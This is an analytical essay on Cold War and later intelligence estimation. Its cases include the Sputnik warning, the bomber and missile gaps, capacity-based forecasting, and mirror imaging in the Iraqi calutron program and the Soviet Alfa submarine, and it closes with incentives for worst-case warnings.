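At Eisenhower's news conference on 9 October, Merriman Smith of United Press cited the satellite and the Soviet claim of an ICBM, then asked, "what are we going to do about it?" (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1957). Eisenhower said the American program had never been a race, but did not mention that he had been warned. Senator Stuart Symington wanted a special session of Congress, and Senator Lyndon Johnson joked that the better American satellite might come with chrome trim and automatic windshield wipers.

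How much Congress knew is unclear. Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, told a journalist that the CIA had kept senior members completely informed, and according to the CIA's history of its scientific office, a few members did hear about the satellite. But when staff checked in January 1958, they found records of eight briefings on Soviet missiles to two committees in 1956 and 1957, and none of the records mentioned the satellite estimate. Representative William Minshall, who accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch", had almost certainly never heard of the estimate.

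Many scientists knew about the Soviet plans. The Eisenhower Library's *Sputnik and Space Race* lists a news release about them that the National Academy of Sciences proposed in June 1957. But scientists at the Washington conference had just heard that the satellite was still undergoing tests, so the date could surprise even those who expected a launch. Some people may also have doubted the satellite's weight. Eisenhower told the council that, according to a Soviet academician, someone in America had put a decimal point in the wrong place.

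Secrecy explains part of the public's shock. Americans could not read the March estimate, and Eisenhower did not want to reveal what the U-2 had photographed, even after Dulles advised him in November to make the plane's capabilities public. But the estimate added little to what the Soviets had said, and an official could have repeated their announcements without exposing any secrets. Most Americans seem to have discounted those announcements because they assumed their country led in rocketry. The White House had encouraged them to expect an American satellite, and nobody had told them the administration had chosen not to hurry.

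### Three failures under one name

If "surprise" means failing to predict the launch, analysts were not surprised on the main question. However, they gave no date more precise than a year, and they expected the ICBM later than it came.

It can also mean that they failed to communicate. The president had the estimate, but it gave the satellite little prominence. The satellite was the last of fourteen conclusions in the March document, after antiaircraft missiles, missiles for bombers and missiles for submarines. The CIA's *A Study of National Intelligence Estimates on the USSR 1950-1957*, written by an estimator, describes the agency's judgments of Soviet science as generally correct but says they "lacked impact" because the writers saved their emphasis for the danger of war. Scoville said in 1961 that on Sputnik "we guessed right, but still did not succeed", and that harder facts would have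 made the warning more persuasive. Ryan and Keeley doubt that more facts would have changed Eisenhower's policy, and they are probably right, since his reasons for choosing Vanguard did not depend on when the Soviets would launch.

Finally, it can mean that the government failed to foresee the reaction. The Space Review's *Apollo's shadow* blames senior political leaders, which is mostly fair. Eisenhower had been told about the prestige at stake and gave it less weight than his advisers did. But his advisers underrated the reaction too. The warnings that Ryan and Keeley quote mostly concern America's standing in the world, and diplomats did report damage abroad, though most allied governments reacted calmly. None of these warnings described Americans losing confidence in their own government, schools or scientists.

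### Blamed for complacency

CIA officials saw at once that they would be blamed. On 11 October Frank Wisner, who ran the agency's covert operations, proposed sending a message to important stations abroad to counter press reports of another intelligence failure. In November newspapers learned that Scoville had said a few hours before the launch that an announcement at any time would not surprise the CIA, and one headline put the agency's "foresight" in quotation marks.

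Work on Soviet missiles became more important and better staffed. A panel of outside experts thought the United States was two to three years behind the Soviets in experience with ballistic missiles, and recommended that the CIA expand its technical staff and deal directly with American missile companies. The CIA's leaders set up a task force on missiles. Congress and the administration asked for many more briefings, and analysts enjoyed the attention.

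They also wrote more urgently. In a special estimate of December 1957, the CIA (1957) and other agencies thought the Soviets might already be building ICBMs on a "crash" basis, and the alarm over a "missile gap" followed. Dulles had told the National Security Council three weeks before Sputnik that the analysts were reconsidering the ICBM date, and the Soviet tests of August and September gave them good reason to, so fear of public blame need not explain their higher estimates.

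The fear of seeming complacent also predated Sputnik. The reviewer of 1958, looking back over estimates since 1950, wrote that he and his colleagues had been anxious "above all things" not to give readers an excuse for complacency. Sputnik gave them a public example of the penalty for appearing calm, although it was the president who had appeared calm and they had predicted the date correctly.

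## Why is capacity a poor guide to output?

In the special estimate of December 1957, American analysts discussed a Soviet force of 500 ICBMs. They had no evidence that the Soviets planned to build that many. They chose the number to measure how fast Soviet industry could produce and deploy missiles, but it came to sound like a forecast. In 1961 the Soviets had deployed four ICBMs. Analysts had already made much the same error with heavy bombers.

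### From a factory to a forecast

The number of weapons that a factory delivers in a year is the product of three quantities:

output = capacity × share used × yield

Capacity is the most the factory could make if it worked on nothing else and never stopped. The share used is the fraction of that capacity managers devote to the weapon. Yield is the fraction of finished weapons that pass inspection and reach military units. If leaders never order the weapon, or stop ordering it after a year, the factory's size no longer matters.

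Equating output with capacity considers only how much a plant could produce, and even that is hard to know from outside. An analyst who can see only the roof of an aircraft plant has to assume how much floor space each aircraft needs, how many shifts the staff work and how quickly they speed up with practice.

In this invented example, an analyst forecasts how many bombers a plant will deliver over the next four years.

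| Step | Analyst's figure | True figure | Analyst's figure ÷ true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity per year | 100 bombers | 80 bombers | 1.25 |
| Share used | 75% | 60% | 1.25 |
| Yield | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Years of production that leaders order | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Bombers delivered | 270 | 72 | 3.75 |

None of the first three errors is larger than 25 percent, but together they nearly double the annual rate, from 36 bombers to between 67 and 68. The fourth error doubles the forecast again.

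If the analyst had guessed too low at one step, that would have canceled some of the error. But the share used and the yield cannot exceed 100 percent, so leaving them out for lack of information can only make the estimate too high. Capacity can be wrong in either direction, as the low estimates of Soviet uranium showed. Better photographs of the plant would improve the estimate of capacity, and perhaps of the share used, but not of the number of years, which depends on when the leaders change their minds.

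### The bomber gap

The bomber gap was the belief, in the mid-1950s, that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range bombers. It replaced a much better forecast from 1954, when American analysts projected about 100 Soviet jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. The Soviets eventually built fewer than 100 of the jet bomber Americans called the Bison.

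An air display in Moscow in 1955 changed the analysts' minds. The Soviets apparently flew the same ten Bisons past the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers thought there were at least 20. An air force never has all its aircraft fit to fly, so analysts allowed for others on the ground and arrived at a possible total of 40. The ten were probably all the Bisons in existence. Allowing for grounded aircraft would have been sensible for an established force, but the Soviets seem to have made a special effort to get every Bison into the air that day. In July they showed three Bears, a heavy bomber with turboprop engines, and analysts concluded that it too was in series production.

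In January 1957 the analysts forecast that the Soviets would have 500 Bison and 300 Bear bombers in operational units by mid-1960. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* reports that they never fielded more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 fitted out as aerial tankers, so the forecast was at least four times the actual number. The tanker forecasts were worse. In 1954 analysts expected 850 tankers by 1959, though the Soviet air force had no experience with aerial refueling, and it acquired about 70.

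The analysts soon had evidence against the bomber forecast. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, the first U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, in the summer of 1956, disproved an Air Force claim that the Soviets already had almost 100 Bisons. In May 1957, the agency's estimators judged that operational units had 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. That was about a third of the force they had projected the previous summer for mid-1957, which was about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears.

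To reach 500 Bisons by mid-1960, the Soviets would have had to add about twelve a month for the next three years. The CIA memorandum *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (16 May 1957) agreed that the figure of 800 bombers was now in question. It advised against correcting that figure on its own, because new evidence on production was coming in and the estimators preferred to revise all the military forecasts together. Twelve days later the agencies approved another paper that repeated the old forecast.

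That paper, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), helps explain why counting the aircraft had so little effect. It examined whether the Soviets might be fooling American intelligence, so the analysts had to set out the basis for their bomber forecast. They wrote that it rested more on "deduction and argument" than on tangible evidence. They reasoned that the Soviets needed a powerful force that could strike other continents and would have to rely mainly on manned bombers for some years, so they would build heavy bombers. The analysts noted that an error in their count of existing bombers would change the forecast for 1960 only slightly, because it depended so much on this argument.

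From the argument, analysts could predict that the Soviets would build heavy bombers, but not whether they would build 150 or 800. To get a number, they also needed some view of what the factories could produce.

The CIA's *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* (1957), one of a series on Soviet aircraft plants, covers the plant that made the Bison. CIA economists measured its roofs on aerial photographs that the Germans had taken in September 1942. They added upper stories from the accounts of former prisoners of war, and new buildings from recent photographs taken on the ground. They estimated at least 2.8 million square feet of floor, about 190,000 of it in the final assembly area. They did not know how the assembly building was laid out inside, or for certain what the three newest buildings were for. The study contains no figures for shifts or for how fast the staff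 were learning, and an analyst would need both to convert floor area into bombers. It came out in October 1957, too late to have caused the forecast of 800.

The plant was one of the five largest of its kind in the Soviet Union. In 1960 it built just under two Bisons a month, according to a CIA review of that year's aircraft production. *Soviet Aircraft Production*, a CIA briefing from June 1959, had suggested that the Soviets might be making a few heavy bombers just to preserve the plant's capacity and keep its skilled workers together. If so, they were paying for capacity they had chosen not to use. From outside, such a plant can look much like one building a large fleet.

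*Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* compared the intelligence agencies' annual estimates for the White House staff. In 1957 the agencies expected the Soviets to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960. In 1958 they lowered that forecast to 100 to 200, which proved right. They lowered it because they thought the Soviets had probably decided, within the previous year or so, to forgo a rapid buildup of their current heavy bombers. The agencies had corrected their assumption about how many bombers the Soviets would choose to build, the part of the calculation for which they had the least evidence.

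### The missile gap

The analysts tried to stop readers from mistaking their missile figures for forecasts. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, the special estimate of December 1957, they wrote that they had "arbitrarily" defined a substantial capability as 500 ICBMs. In the next full estimate on missiles, NIE 11-5-58 of 19 August 1958 (printed as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*), they expected the Soviets to have their first ten ICBMs ready during 1959. They judged Soviet industry capable of producing and deploying 100 by some time in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or at the latest 1962. In footnotes to the figures of 100 and 500, they explained that these did not represent "probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles".

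But the analysts' own wording made the misreading much more likely. In December 1957 their first conclusion was that the Soviets would seek a "substantial" ICBM capability as rapidly as possible. A reader who looked up the definition of "substantial" would conclude that the Soviets were going to build 500 missiles as fast as they could. In August 1958 the analysts again thought that Soviet planners wanted a sizeable force "at the earliest practicable date", though they admitted that they had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs. Garthoff, looking back, treats the December 1957 figures as a forecast of missiles deployed, which loses the distinction the analysts had drawn.

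The analysts considered the industrial side of the calculation carefully. The CIA's *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959), a memorandum from that February, explains that the Soviets would have to make considerably more than 500 missiles to have 500 at launch sites, because they would use up some in testing and training. Making the missiles was only a fraction of the work, since the Soviets also had to build launch sites, train crews and organize supplies. Production would start slowly, so the first 100 missiles would take about half as long as the full 500. In November 1958, after reviewing all of this with outside consultants, the analysts lengthened the probable buildup from two years to three.

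This was a careful calculation about factories, but in April 1960 the CIA still could not identify any plant that was making ICBMs (CIA 1960). Its analysts thought Sverdlovsk and Kuybyshev were the most likely sites, and acknowledged that their conclusions about the pace of production depended mainly on indirect and often ambiguous information.

The analysts also had trouble interpreting the test flights. By August 1958 the Soviets had fired at least four and possibly six ICBMs over about 3,500 nautical miles, and then came a long pause. In November the analysts still kept 1959 as the probable date for the first ten missiles. They cited earlier Soviet successes with rockets and a growing suspicion that the Soviets approached testing differently from what they had expected. A month later they added that the Soviets might be relying on fewer long flights and more component tests. Trying not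 to mirror-image made the analysts less willing to see the pause as a sign of delay. Garthoff writes that by 1961 they recognized it as evidence of problems the Soviets had not yet solved.

In a February 1960 estimate printed as the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, analysts calculated that 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 would make the Soviets very confident of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. This was a different kind of number, an estimate of how many missiles a Soviet planner might want for a particular attack. It was close to the 500 that the analysts had earlier chosen arbitrarily, so a reader might easily have thought that one number confirmed the other.

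The CIA expected a lower number. According to its *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agency had estimated in 1960 that the Soviets would have 150 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961, while the armed services' forecasts ran from 50 to 200. On 6 September 1961 the agency's acting director, General Cabell, sent the White House a paper for the president. He wrote that the current figure of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high" (Cabell, 1961, *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*).

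| When analysts gave the figure | ICBMs or launchers | Date it applied to | What it described |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 | 1961, or 1962 at the latest | What the Soviets could deploy |
| February 1960 | 400–500 | Mid-1961 | What a successful attack on American bases might require |
| 1960 | 150 | Mid-1961 | What the CIA expected |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | Mid-1961 | What the CIA thought was there |
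| September 1961 | 10–25 | September 1961 | What most of the agencies thought was there |
| Looking back | 4 | 1961 | What was there |

The agencies issued the September figure on the 21st, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Garthoff credits several sources for the change, above all satellite photographs. The published text still has many deletions, but it shows how the analysts could draw a conclusion from finding so little. They had learned that launch sites in the field closely resembled the installations at the Soviet test ranges, so they knew what to look for. They believed they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. There they had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes, two of them in places they had not suspected. Many of the places they had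 suspected turned out to be empty.

The top of the estimated range, 25 launchers, allowed for complexes not yet found, while the bottom allowed for the Soviets being able to fire only a token salvo from a few launchers. The Soviets had deployed four missiles, so the bottom was closer to the truth.

### The choice that analysts missed

In September 1961 the analysts thought the main cause was a Soviet choice. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable, but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. The analysts now believed that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to field only a few and speed up the development of a smaller successor. If that date is right, the leaders made this decision at about the time American analysts wrote that the Soviets wanted a sizeable force as early as practicable.

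The analysts had no record of any such decision. They inferred it from the small force and from the tests of new missiles that had begun early in 1961. The same evidence would also fit if the Soviets had tried to deploy the first missile, run into trouble and given up. The analysts mentioned that the Soviets might have started one or more sites and then canceled them. According to Cabell's paper, the Soviets could have deployed considerably more ICBMs than they did. That may be true, but it was also a convenient view for an agency that had just spent three years estimating Soviet capability.

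There is good evidence that Soviet industry could build missile forces on a large scale. The September estimate also covered missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. The analysts estimated that there were 250 to 300 launchers for these missiles, and photographs confirmed a wide belt of launch sites from the Baltic to the southern Ukraine. So the Soviets had carried out a large deployment program in those years, but with shorter-range missiles. They had apparently wanted more of these, and fewer intercontinental missiles, than the American analysts had supposed.

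The analysts also had a clue about the first Soviet ICBM. In August 1958 they wrote that a missile big enough to carry a heavy warhead an intercontinental distance would create "serious logistical and operational problems", and they took this as a reason to think the Soviets had designed their ICBM for a warhead of about 2,000 pounds rather than 5,000. They could also have concluded that the Soviets might build a huge missile and then decide not to deploy many.

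The bombers offered a precedent. According to the CIA's history, the Soviets apparently never thought the Bison satisfactory, and by the late 1950s they had decided to concentrate on ICBMs. The analysts had raised that possibility in a foreword of March 1956. In their 1958 annual estimate, they recognized that the Soviets had passed up a rapid buildup of unsatisfactory bombers, yet they still credited Soviet industry with 500 ICBMs by 1961 or 1962. They may have thought, reasonably, that fewer bombers meant more money and urgency for missiles. But it did not follow that the Soviets would spend the money on the first missile that worked.

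Soviet propaganda made the error harder to correct. Soviet leaders used their successes in space to make people believe they had a large ICBM force. Their announcements about Sputnik had been true, but their missile claims deserved skepticism.

### When the method works

Estimating output from capacity can work if the analyst has measured the bottleneck and knows that the owner has a strong reason to use it fully. The bottleneck is the step that limits the whole program, which may not be the largest building. For Soviet ICBMs, it was better to count launch sites than missile factories because launch sites took more than a year to build and were hard to hide from satellites. A launch site under construction was also evidence that the government had already decided to deploy something.

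The analysts' September 1961 forecast shows the difference. They estimated that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 ICBM launchers in mid-1963, based on the number of launch complexes, each with eight launchers. For the low figure, they assumed that six complexes were under construction and that the Soviets would begin two more by the end of the year. That makes 64 launchers, or 74 with the ten that might already exist. For the high figure, they assumed eight complexes under construction and four more soon, which makes 96 launchers, or 121 with the 25 that might already exist.

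According to Garthoff, the Soviet force leveled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965. He gives no figure for mid-1963, when it may still have been growing. Measured against the full 209, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8. The August 1958 figure of 500, if read as a forecast for 1961, was too high by a factor of 125.

The incentive to use capacity fully is often easier to judge for a business than for an army. A company that can sell everything it makes at a profit has an obvious reason to run its plant at full capacity, and an AI developer has a similar reason to keep its expensive chips busy, whatever work they are doing. A military planner may prefer to wait, because missiles bring in no money and become obsolete on their launchers. The analysts knew that Soviet leaders feared American bombers and wanted a force that could threaten the United States, and they thought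 this gave the Soviets a reason to build at full speed. But a government in that position might decide that 500 clumsy missiles in 1961 were worth less than a better force two or three years later.

Analysts can still use capacity as an upper limit when they do not know what the owner will decide, provided they also work out what a full effort would look like. In September 1961, analysts thought the Soviets could add 100 or possibly 150 launchers a year from about 1963. That would require starting a major program of site construction within the next year, which the analysts expected to see if it happened.

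## How do analysts miss a method their own engineers rejected?

Analysts who watch for construction also have to recognize what they see. During the Gulf War of 1991, military planners thought that a large complex at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, might be a missile factory or a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. It was an enrichment plant, but Iraq was equipping it with calutrons. American physicists had invented calutrons for the atomic bomb program during the Second World War, and the United States had stopped using them to make bomb material soon afterwards.

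People can mirror-image a rival's goals, organization, pace or technical methods. India's 1998 nuclear tests are the usual example for goals. Assuming that a rival's ship needs as large a crew as one's own is an example for organization, and the American timetable for the Soviet bomb is one for pace. A wrong guess about method is especially hard to correct because it determines what analysts look for. If they expect centrifuges, they ask for reports of centrifuge parts and learn little about other methods.

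### How a calutron works

Only 0.72 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that bomb makers want. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically but is about 1 percent heavier. Weapons-grade uranium should be more than 80 percent uranium-235, according to *Iraq's calutrons* (Gsponer and Hurni, 1995).

A calutron sorts the two isotopes by weight. Operators turn a uranium compound into electrically charged atoms, or ions, and accelerate them into a vacuum tank between the poles of a large magnet. The magnetic field bends their paths into semicircles. The heavier ions bend slightly less and land farther out, so two pockets can catch the two streams separately. The distance between the streams when they land is

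gap = R × m/M

where R is the radius of the path, m is the difference in mass between the isotopes (3 units) and M is their average mass (about 238). With a radius of one meter, the gap is 1.26 centimeters.

Each stream also spreads out as it travels. In the simplest design, the streams overlap unless the ions leave the source within about 6.4 degrees of the center line, which makes it hard to use a strong beam. Gsponer and Hurni put the practical limit at about 100 milliamps. Running continuously for a year, a beam of that strength carries less than eight kilograms of uranium, of which 56 grams is uranium-235. To collect 50 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, a country would need about 1,000 machines, plus about 300 more for a second stage to reach weapons grade.

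The Americans had built on that scale at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where 1,152 calutrons made about six kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a month in the first half of 1945. But operators had to keep stopping the machines to empty the pockets and recover uranium from the tank walls. By mid-1945 gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas passes continuously through porous barriers, was cheaper.

Western specialists knew that calutrons worked but could not see why anyone would choose them. A review of enrichment methods that Gsponer and Hurni otherwise admire called the calutron "no longer a viable process". Intelligence agencies also assumed that they would detect a plant that was so large and used so much power at an early stage, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

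The American government had published the technical details of the enrichment process in the late 1940s and the 1950s, because the physics was too widely known to keep secret and officials believed that no country would use the process to make bomb material. Anyone who did want to use it could therefore find full instructions in a library. The Los Angeles Times (1991) described it as the enrichment method most completely covered in the scientific literature.

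### Why calutrons suited Iraq

Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had turned to enrichment after Israel bombed their Osirak reactor in 1981. Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, explain in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) why calutrons were a sensible choice. Iraq had cheap electricity, including hydroelectric capacity that stood idle much of the time. It rejected gaseous diffusion partly because buying the supplies would attract attention.

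Iraq also needed far fewer machines than the American example suggested. Its designers planned 70 first-stage calutrons at Tarmiya. Each would have four ion sources of 150 milliamps, so one machine would carry six times the current that Gsponer and Hurni give as the usual limit. A magnetic field that weakened toward the edge helped focus the beams, and computer controls were meant to keep the machines running 55 percent of the time. With a second stage of 20 smaller machines, the plant could in theory have made about 14 kilograms of uranium-235 a year. Davis and Kay put its designed output higher, at 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for one or two bombs.

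Calutrons require magnets, vacuum pumps, power supplies and electronics. Export controls did not cover this equipment, which any physics laboratory might buy. The magnets were the most conspicuous, since a complete one weighed more than 50 tons. Iraq's state electricity company ordered the iron cores from a European foundry in a rough shape chosen to avoid suspicion, and Iraqi factories machined them into their final shape.

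In 1979 an Iraqi engineer visited CERN, the European physics laboratory in Geneva, and asked detailed questions about an unusual magnet. The engineer said Iraq might use one like it to store energy, but energy storage would have required a superconducting magnet, which this was not. André Gsponer, a physicist who worked on the experiment that used the magnet, concluded that Iraq wanted calutrons. He mentioned Iraq's interest in large magnets in a draft paper and showed it to several scientists, but then cut the passage, partly because he feared for his own and his colleagues' safety. Journals rejected even the shortened paper. His account suggests that Iraq's interest began before the Osirak bombing, but it does not show that any intelligence agency received the clue.

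### What the inspectors found

At Tarmiya, the first United Nations team found a hall about 80 by 120 meters with an enormous electricity supply, and ruled out centrifuges and missiles. A defector then described a huge calutron project. On 28 June 1991, Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of a military compound west of Baghdad. Some inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Others drove around the site and photographed the convoy, which was carrying calutron parts, while Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq soon declared the program.

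Davis and Kay call the failure to consider calutrons a major intelligence error and blame independent experts as well as governments. Mirror imaging was one of several causes. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors had regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site, but their job was to check the material Iraq declared. Davis and Kay also suspect that American support for Iraq in its war with Iran made the program easier to miss. The experts who expected centrifuges were partly right, because Iraq was working on those too and had obtained many of the parts despite export controls. Finding evidence of one enrichment program may have made analysts less likely to look for another.

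Missing the method also led analysts to misjudge the program's pace. In November 1990, American agencies thought Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. In their article, Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one.

That forecast depended on the calutrons improving a great deal. Eight were running when the war began. One of them had ion sources approaching 100 milliamps and was available 15 to 25 percent of the time, which works out to 18 to 30 percent of its designed output. By Iraq's account, Tarmiya had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 percent. The Western specialists had been right that calutrons were troublesome, but Iraq had decided to use them anyway.

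### The shiny submarine

In 1969 people walking along the Neva River in Leningrad saw a small, modern-looking submarine at an old shipyard. American naval analysts first took it for a diesel boat because the yard had built diesel boats before. Herb Lord, a senior analyst, soon decided it was nuclear-powered. Photographs of the yard showed "highly reflective" hull sections, and Lord came to believe the Soviets were building the hull from titanium. The submarine became known in the West as the Alfa.

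Thamm, the analyst who took over the case in 1978, recounts it in *Unravelling a Cold War Mystery* (1993). Thamm was on the winning side but gives the skeptics' reasons fairly. Titanium is lighter and stronger than steel, but it costs three to five times as much, and hot titanium reacts with air, so welders have to shield each weld, usually with argon gas. American experts believed that the Soviets could weld small aircraft parts in sealed chambers, but not a submarine hull in a dirty shipyard. They also believed that Soviet submarine designers improved proven technology gradually and avoided risks.

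Lord asked to see every report that mentioned shiny or oddly colored submarine parts, then searched years of old ones. Similar sections had turned up at a second yard, in Severodvinsk, a city in the far north linked to Leningrad by an inland waterway. Other reports described changes to the assembly halls, unusual railroad cars, and rising production of titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal. Lord ruled out aluminum, stainless steel and glass fiber. That left titanium and ordinary submarine steels, which turn almost black in the open. A 1971 CIA study supported the idea that the Soviets had learned to shape and weld heavy titanium plates.

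Lord argued with the Navy for almost eight years and retired without persuading it. In 1978 the CIA convened a panel of metallurgists, engineers and submarine designers. Most agreed that the shiny objects were submarine parts and were not made of ordinary submarine steel. Many of the leading metallurgists still thought that the Soviets probably could not weld thick titanium plates in a shipyard. One expert produced several dozen formulas to show that titanium alloys dissolve in seawater. A few suggested that the Soviets had covered ordinary parts with aluminum paint to fool the Americans.

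Thamm and CIA colleagues then searched several thousand reports for mentions of titanium and asked for more reporting from human sources. Almost all the reports on the hull work mentioned trouble with the welding, as one would expect if the Soviets were attempting something very difficult. A second panel again doubted that the Soviets could produce titanium hulls in series. This time Naval Intelligence overruled the experts, because the photographs, production reports and human sources supported one another. Its director had Thamm brief the Vice Chief of Naval Operations, who was convinced. Thamm mentions no sample of the metal. In March 1979 the Americans detected an Alfa traveling underwater at more than 40 knots. The detection confirmed the submarine's speed but did not by itself prove what the hull was made of.

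The argument over the size of the Alfa submarine's crew is an example of mirror imaging about organization. Human sources gave numbers from 15 to 45. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the American nuclear submarine program, and his team thought that so few people could not operate a nuclear submarine and that automating so many controls was irresponsible. Analysts set the reports aside for a time, although some Western navies had already automated submarines successfully. In 1981 somebody walking by the Neva saw workers lower a rescue sphere into an Alfa. An engineer calculated from the sphere's estimated diameter that it would hold 37 to 39 people.

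The American builders had good reasons to reject titanium. The first Alfa took seven or eight years to build, instead of the usual one or two, and its reactor failed during sea trials. The Soviets built only seven and had retired them all by the mid-1990s, according to The National Interest's *Russia's Alfa-Class Submarine Had 1 Feature the Navy Can't Hope to Match*. That article gives the Alfa a diving depth of 2,200 feet, about 670 meters, but Covert Shores' *ALFA Class submarine* gives 400 meters. If the lower figure is right, Lord and Thamm were correct about the metal but may have overestimated how deep the submarine could dive.

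### Why one's own experience is still worth using

The best argument for mirror imaging is that the same laws of physics apply everywhere. R. V. Jones, the physicist who built up Britain's scientific intelligence during the Second World War, described a country's own experts as spies on the laws of nature, which "acknowledge no political frontiers" (Jones, 1947, *Scientific Intelligence*). What American metallurgists knew about how hot titanium behaves in air was also true in Leningrad. Experience with calutrons was similarly useful in 1991. According to the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, John Googin, a chemist who had joined the plant in 1944, helped review the inspection data and quickly identified the Iraqi sites.

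Rivals also often copy or parallel each other. In *Scientific and Technical Intelligence Analysis*, an article from the mid-1970s, the CIA analyst Clark says the most common case is the one in which both sides develop a weapon. Clark also considers this case the easiest to analyze, because analysts can ask experts in their own country.

Many measurements cannot be interpreted without some assumption from experience. When the Soviets tested the SS-6, their first ICBM, American analysts intercepted radio signals showing how fast the liquid level fell in two propellant tanks. To turn levels into volumes, they needed the width of each tank. They assumed equal widths, based on what they knew of the rocket and on American technology. They therefore concluded that the engine burned equal volumes of fuel and liquid oxygen, which pointed to the wrong fuel. When the Soviets exhibited the rocket in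 Paris in 1967, the lower tank was visibly narrower. The true ratio was 1.6 to 1, which fitted kerosene, the fuel the Soviets had announced.

Wonus concludes in *The Case of the SS-6* that analysts should base such assumptions on the rival's earlier designs or other evidence about the rival, and seldom on American practice. This is usually good advice, and it would have helped with the SS-6, because other Soviet missiles had design features that the analysts refused to believe in. But earlier designs would have misled analysts about the Alfa, because Soviet submarine builders had been cautious until then.

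### Exotic rivals and backward ones

An analyst trying hard not to mirror-image can make the opposite error and treat the rival as fundamentally different, either much cleverer or much less capable. In the 1970s a senior official outside the intelligence agencies suggested that the Soviets might be putting giant lasers into orbit to destroy American warheads. The project would have cost more than the Apollo program, yet Clark's colleagues spent considerable time on the idea before concluding that the Soviets were not doing it. The belief that Soviet designers always avoided risk was a mild version of the assumption that a rival is backward.

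British experts made both errors over the German V-2 rocket. Some thought such a large rocket was impractical and argued that a photograph of one showed a hoax. Yet Britain's rocket experts estimated that it weighed 80 tons and carried a ten-ton warhead. Jones's section predicted 12 tons with a one-ton warhead, which was close to the truth.

A lone analyst who defies the experts may well be wrong. Clark warns against "crusaders" who set out to prove a case, and Lord would have looked like one. In 1961 Air Force analysts insisted that a new Soviet missile, the SS-8, was even larger than the SS-6, while CIA analysts insisted it was small. Clark thinks both sides stopped judging the evidence objectively, though the missile's appearance in a Moscow parade in 1964 showed that the CIA analysts were right.

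### Telling a reasonable prior from a blinding one

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing new evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that a submarine has a titanium hull. Then a photograph shows a shiny hull section, which is ten times as likely if the hull is titanium as if it is not. The odds of titanium rise from 1:19 to 10:19, or about 34 percent. A second observation of equal strength raises the probability to 84 percent if it is independent of the first. Another photograph of the same section would add little.

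This analyst began as a skeptic but changed their mind, as a reasonable prior allows. If the analyst had begun by giving titanium a probability of zero, no evidence could have raised it. Dismissing every shiny object as painted steel has nearly the same effect, because the analyst is treating the evidence as equally likely whether or not the metal is titanium. A colleague can check for this by asking the analyst, before the next report arrives, what would count as evidence of titanium.

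Asking why engineers at home rejected the method also helps. An objection from physics applies everywhere, but one based on cost, safety or convenience depends on local conditions and may go out of date. Americans abandoned calutrons because they had a cheaper method. That reason did not apply to a country that had spare electricity but could not buy diffusion equipment without being noticed, and computers had since made calutrons easier to run. The objection to titanium was about effort, although it sounded like physics. Argon shielding was a known remedy, and the open question was whether anyone would go to the trouble of using it on an entire hull.

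Experts who have tried a method and failed know its difficulties best, but Clark found that they often feel obliged to discourage everyone else. Jones recommended that analysts treat experts like any other source, recheck the other evidence when an expert's opinion conflicts with it, and question the expert if that evidence holds up. During the war, a leading authority on radio told British officials that German bombers could not be navigating by shortwave beams, because the beams would not bend far enough around the earth to reach aircraft over England. The flight that found the beams in June 1940 was nearly canceled because of that advice.

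Finally, analysts should check whether anyone has looked for the method they consider unlikely. A lack of reports is evidence against the method only if a search would probably have found signs of its use. Western agencies had little reason to search for calutrons in Iraq, so the lack of reports was very weak evidence that Iraq had none.

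## Why do institutions reward worst-case or reassuring estimates?

American agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear program in 1990. In 2002 they wrongly reported that Iraq was rebuilding it. The evidence had changed by then, but so had the mistake that analysts had most reason to fear. Two equally able analysts with the same evidence can disagree about whether to issue a warning only because their superiors punish different errors.

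Suppose an analyst thinks there is a probability p that a threat is real. If the analyst says nothing and the threat is real, the miss costs them M, perhaps in reputation or a lost promotion. If they warn and there is no threat, the false alarm costs them F. The expected cost of silence is p × M, and the expected cost of a warning is (1 − p) × F. Warning is the cheaper choice whenever

p > F / (F + M)

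If an institution penalizes a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm, its analysts do best to warn of any threat that is more than 10 percent likely. If it penalizes a false alarm nine times as heavily as a miss, they do best to keep quiet until the threat is 90 percent likely.

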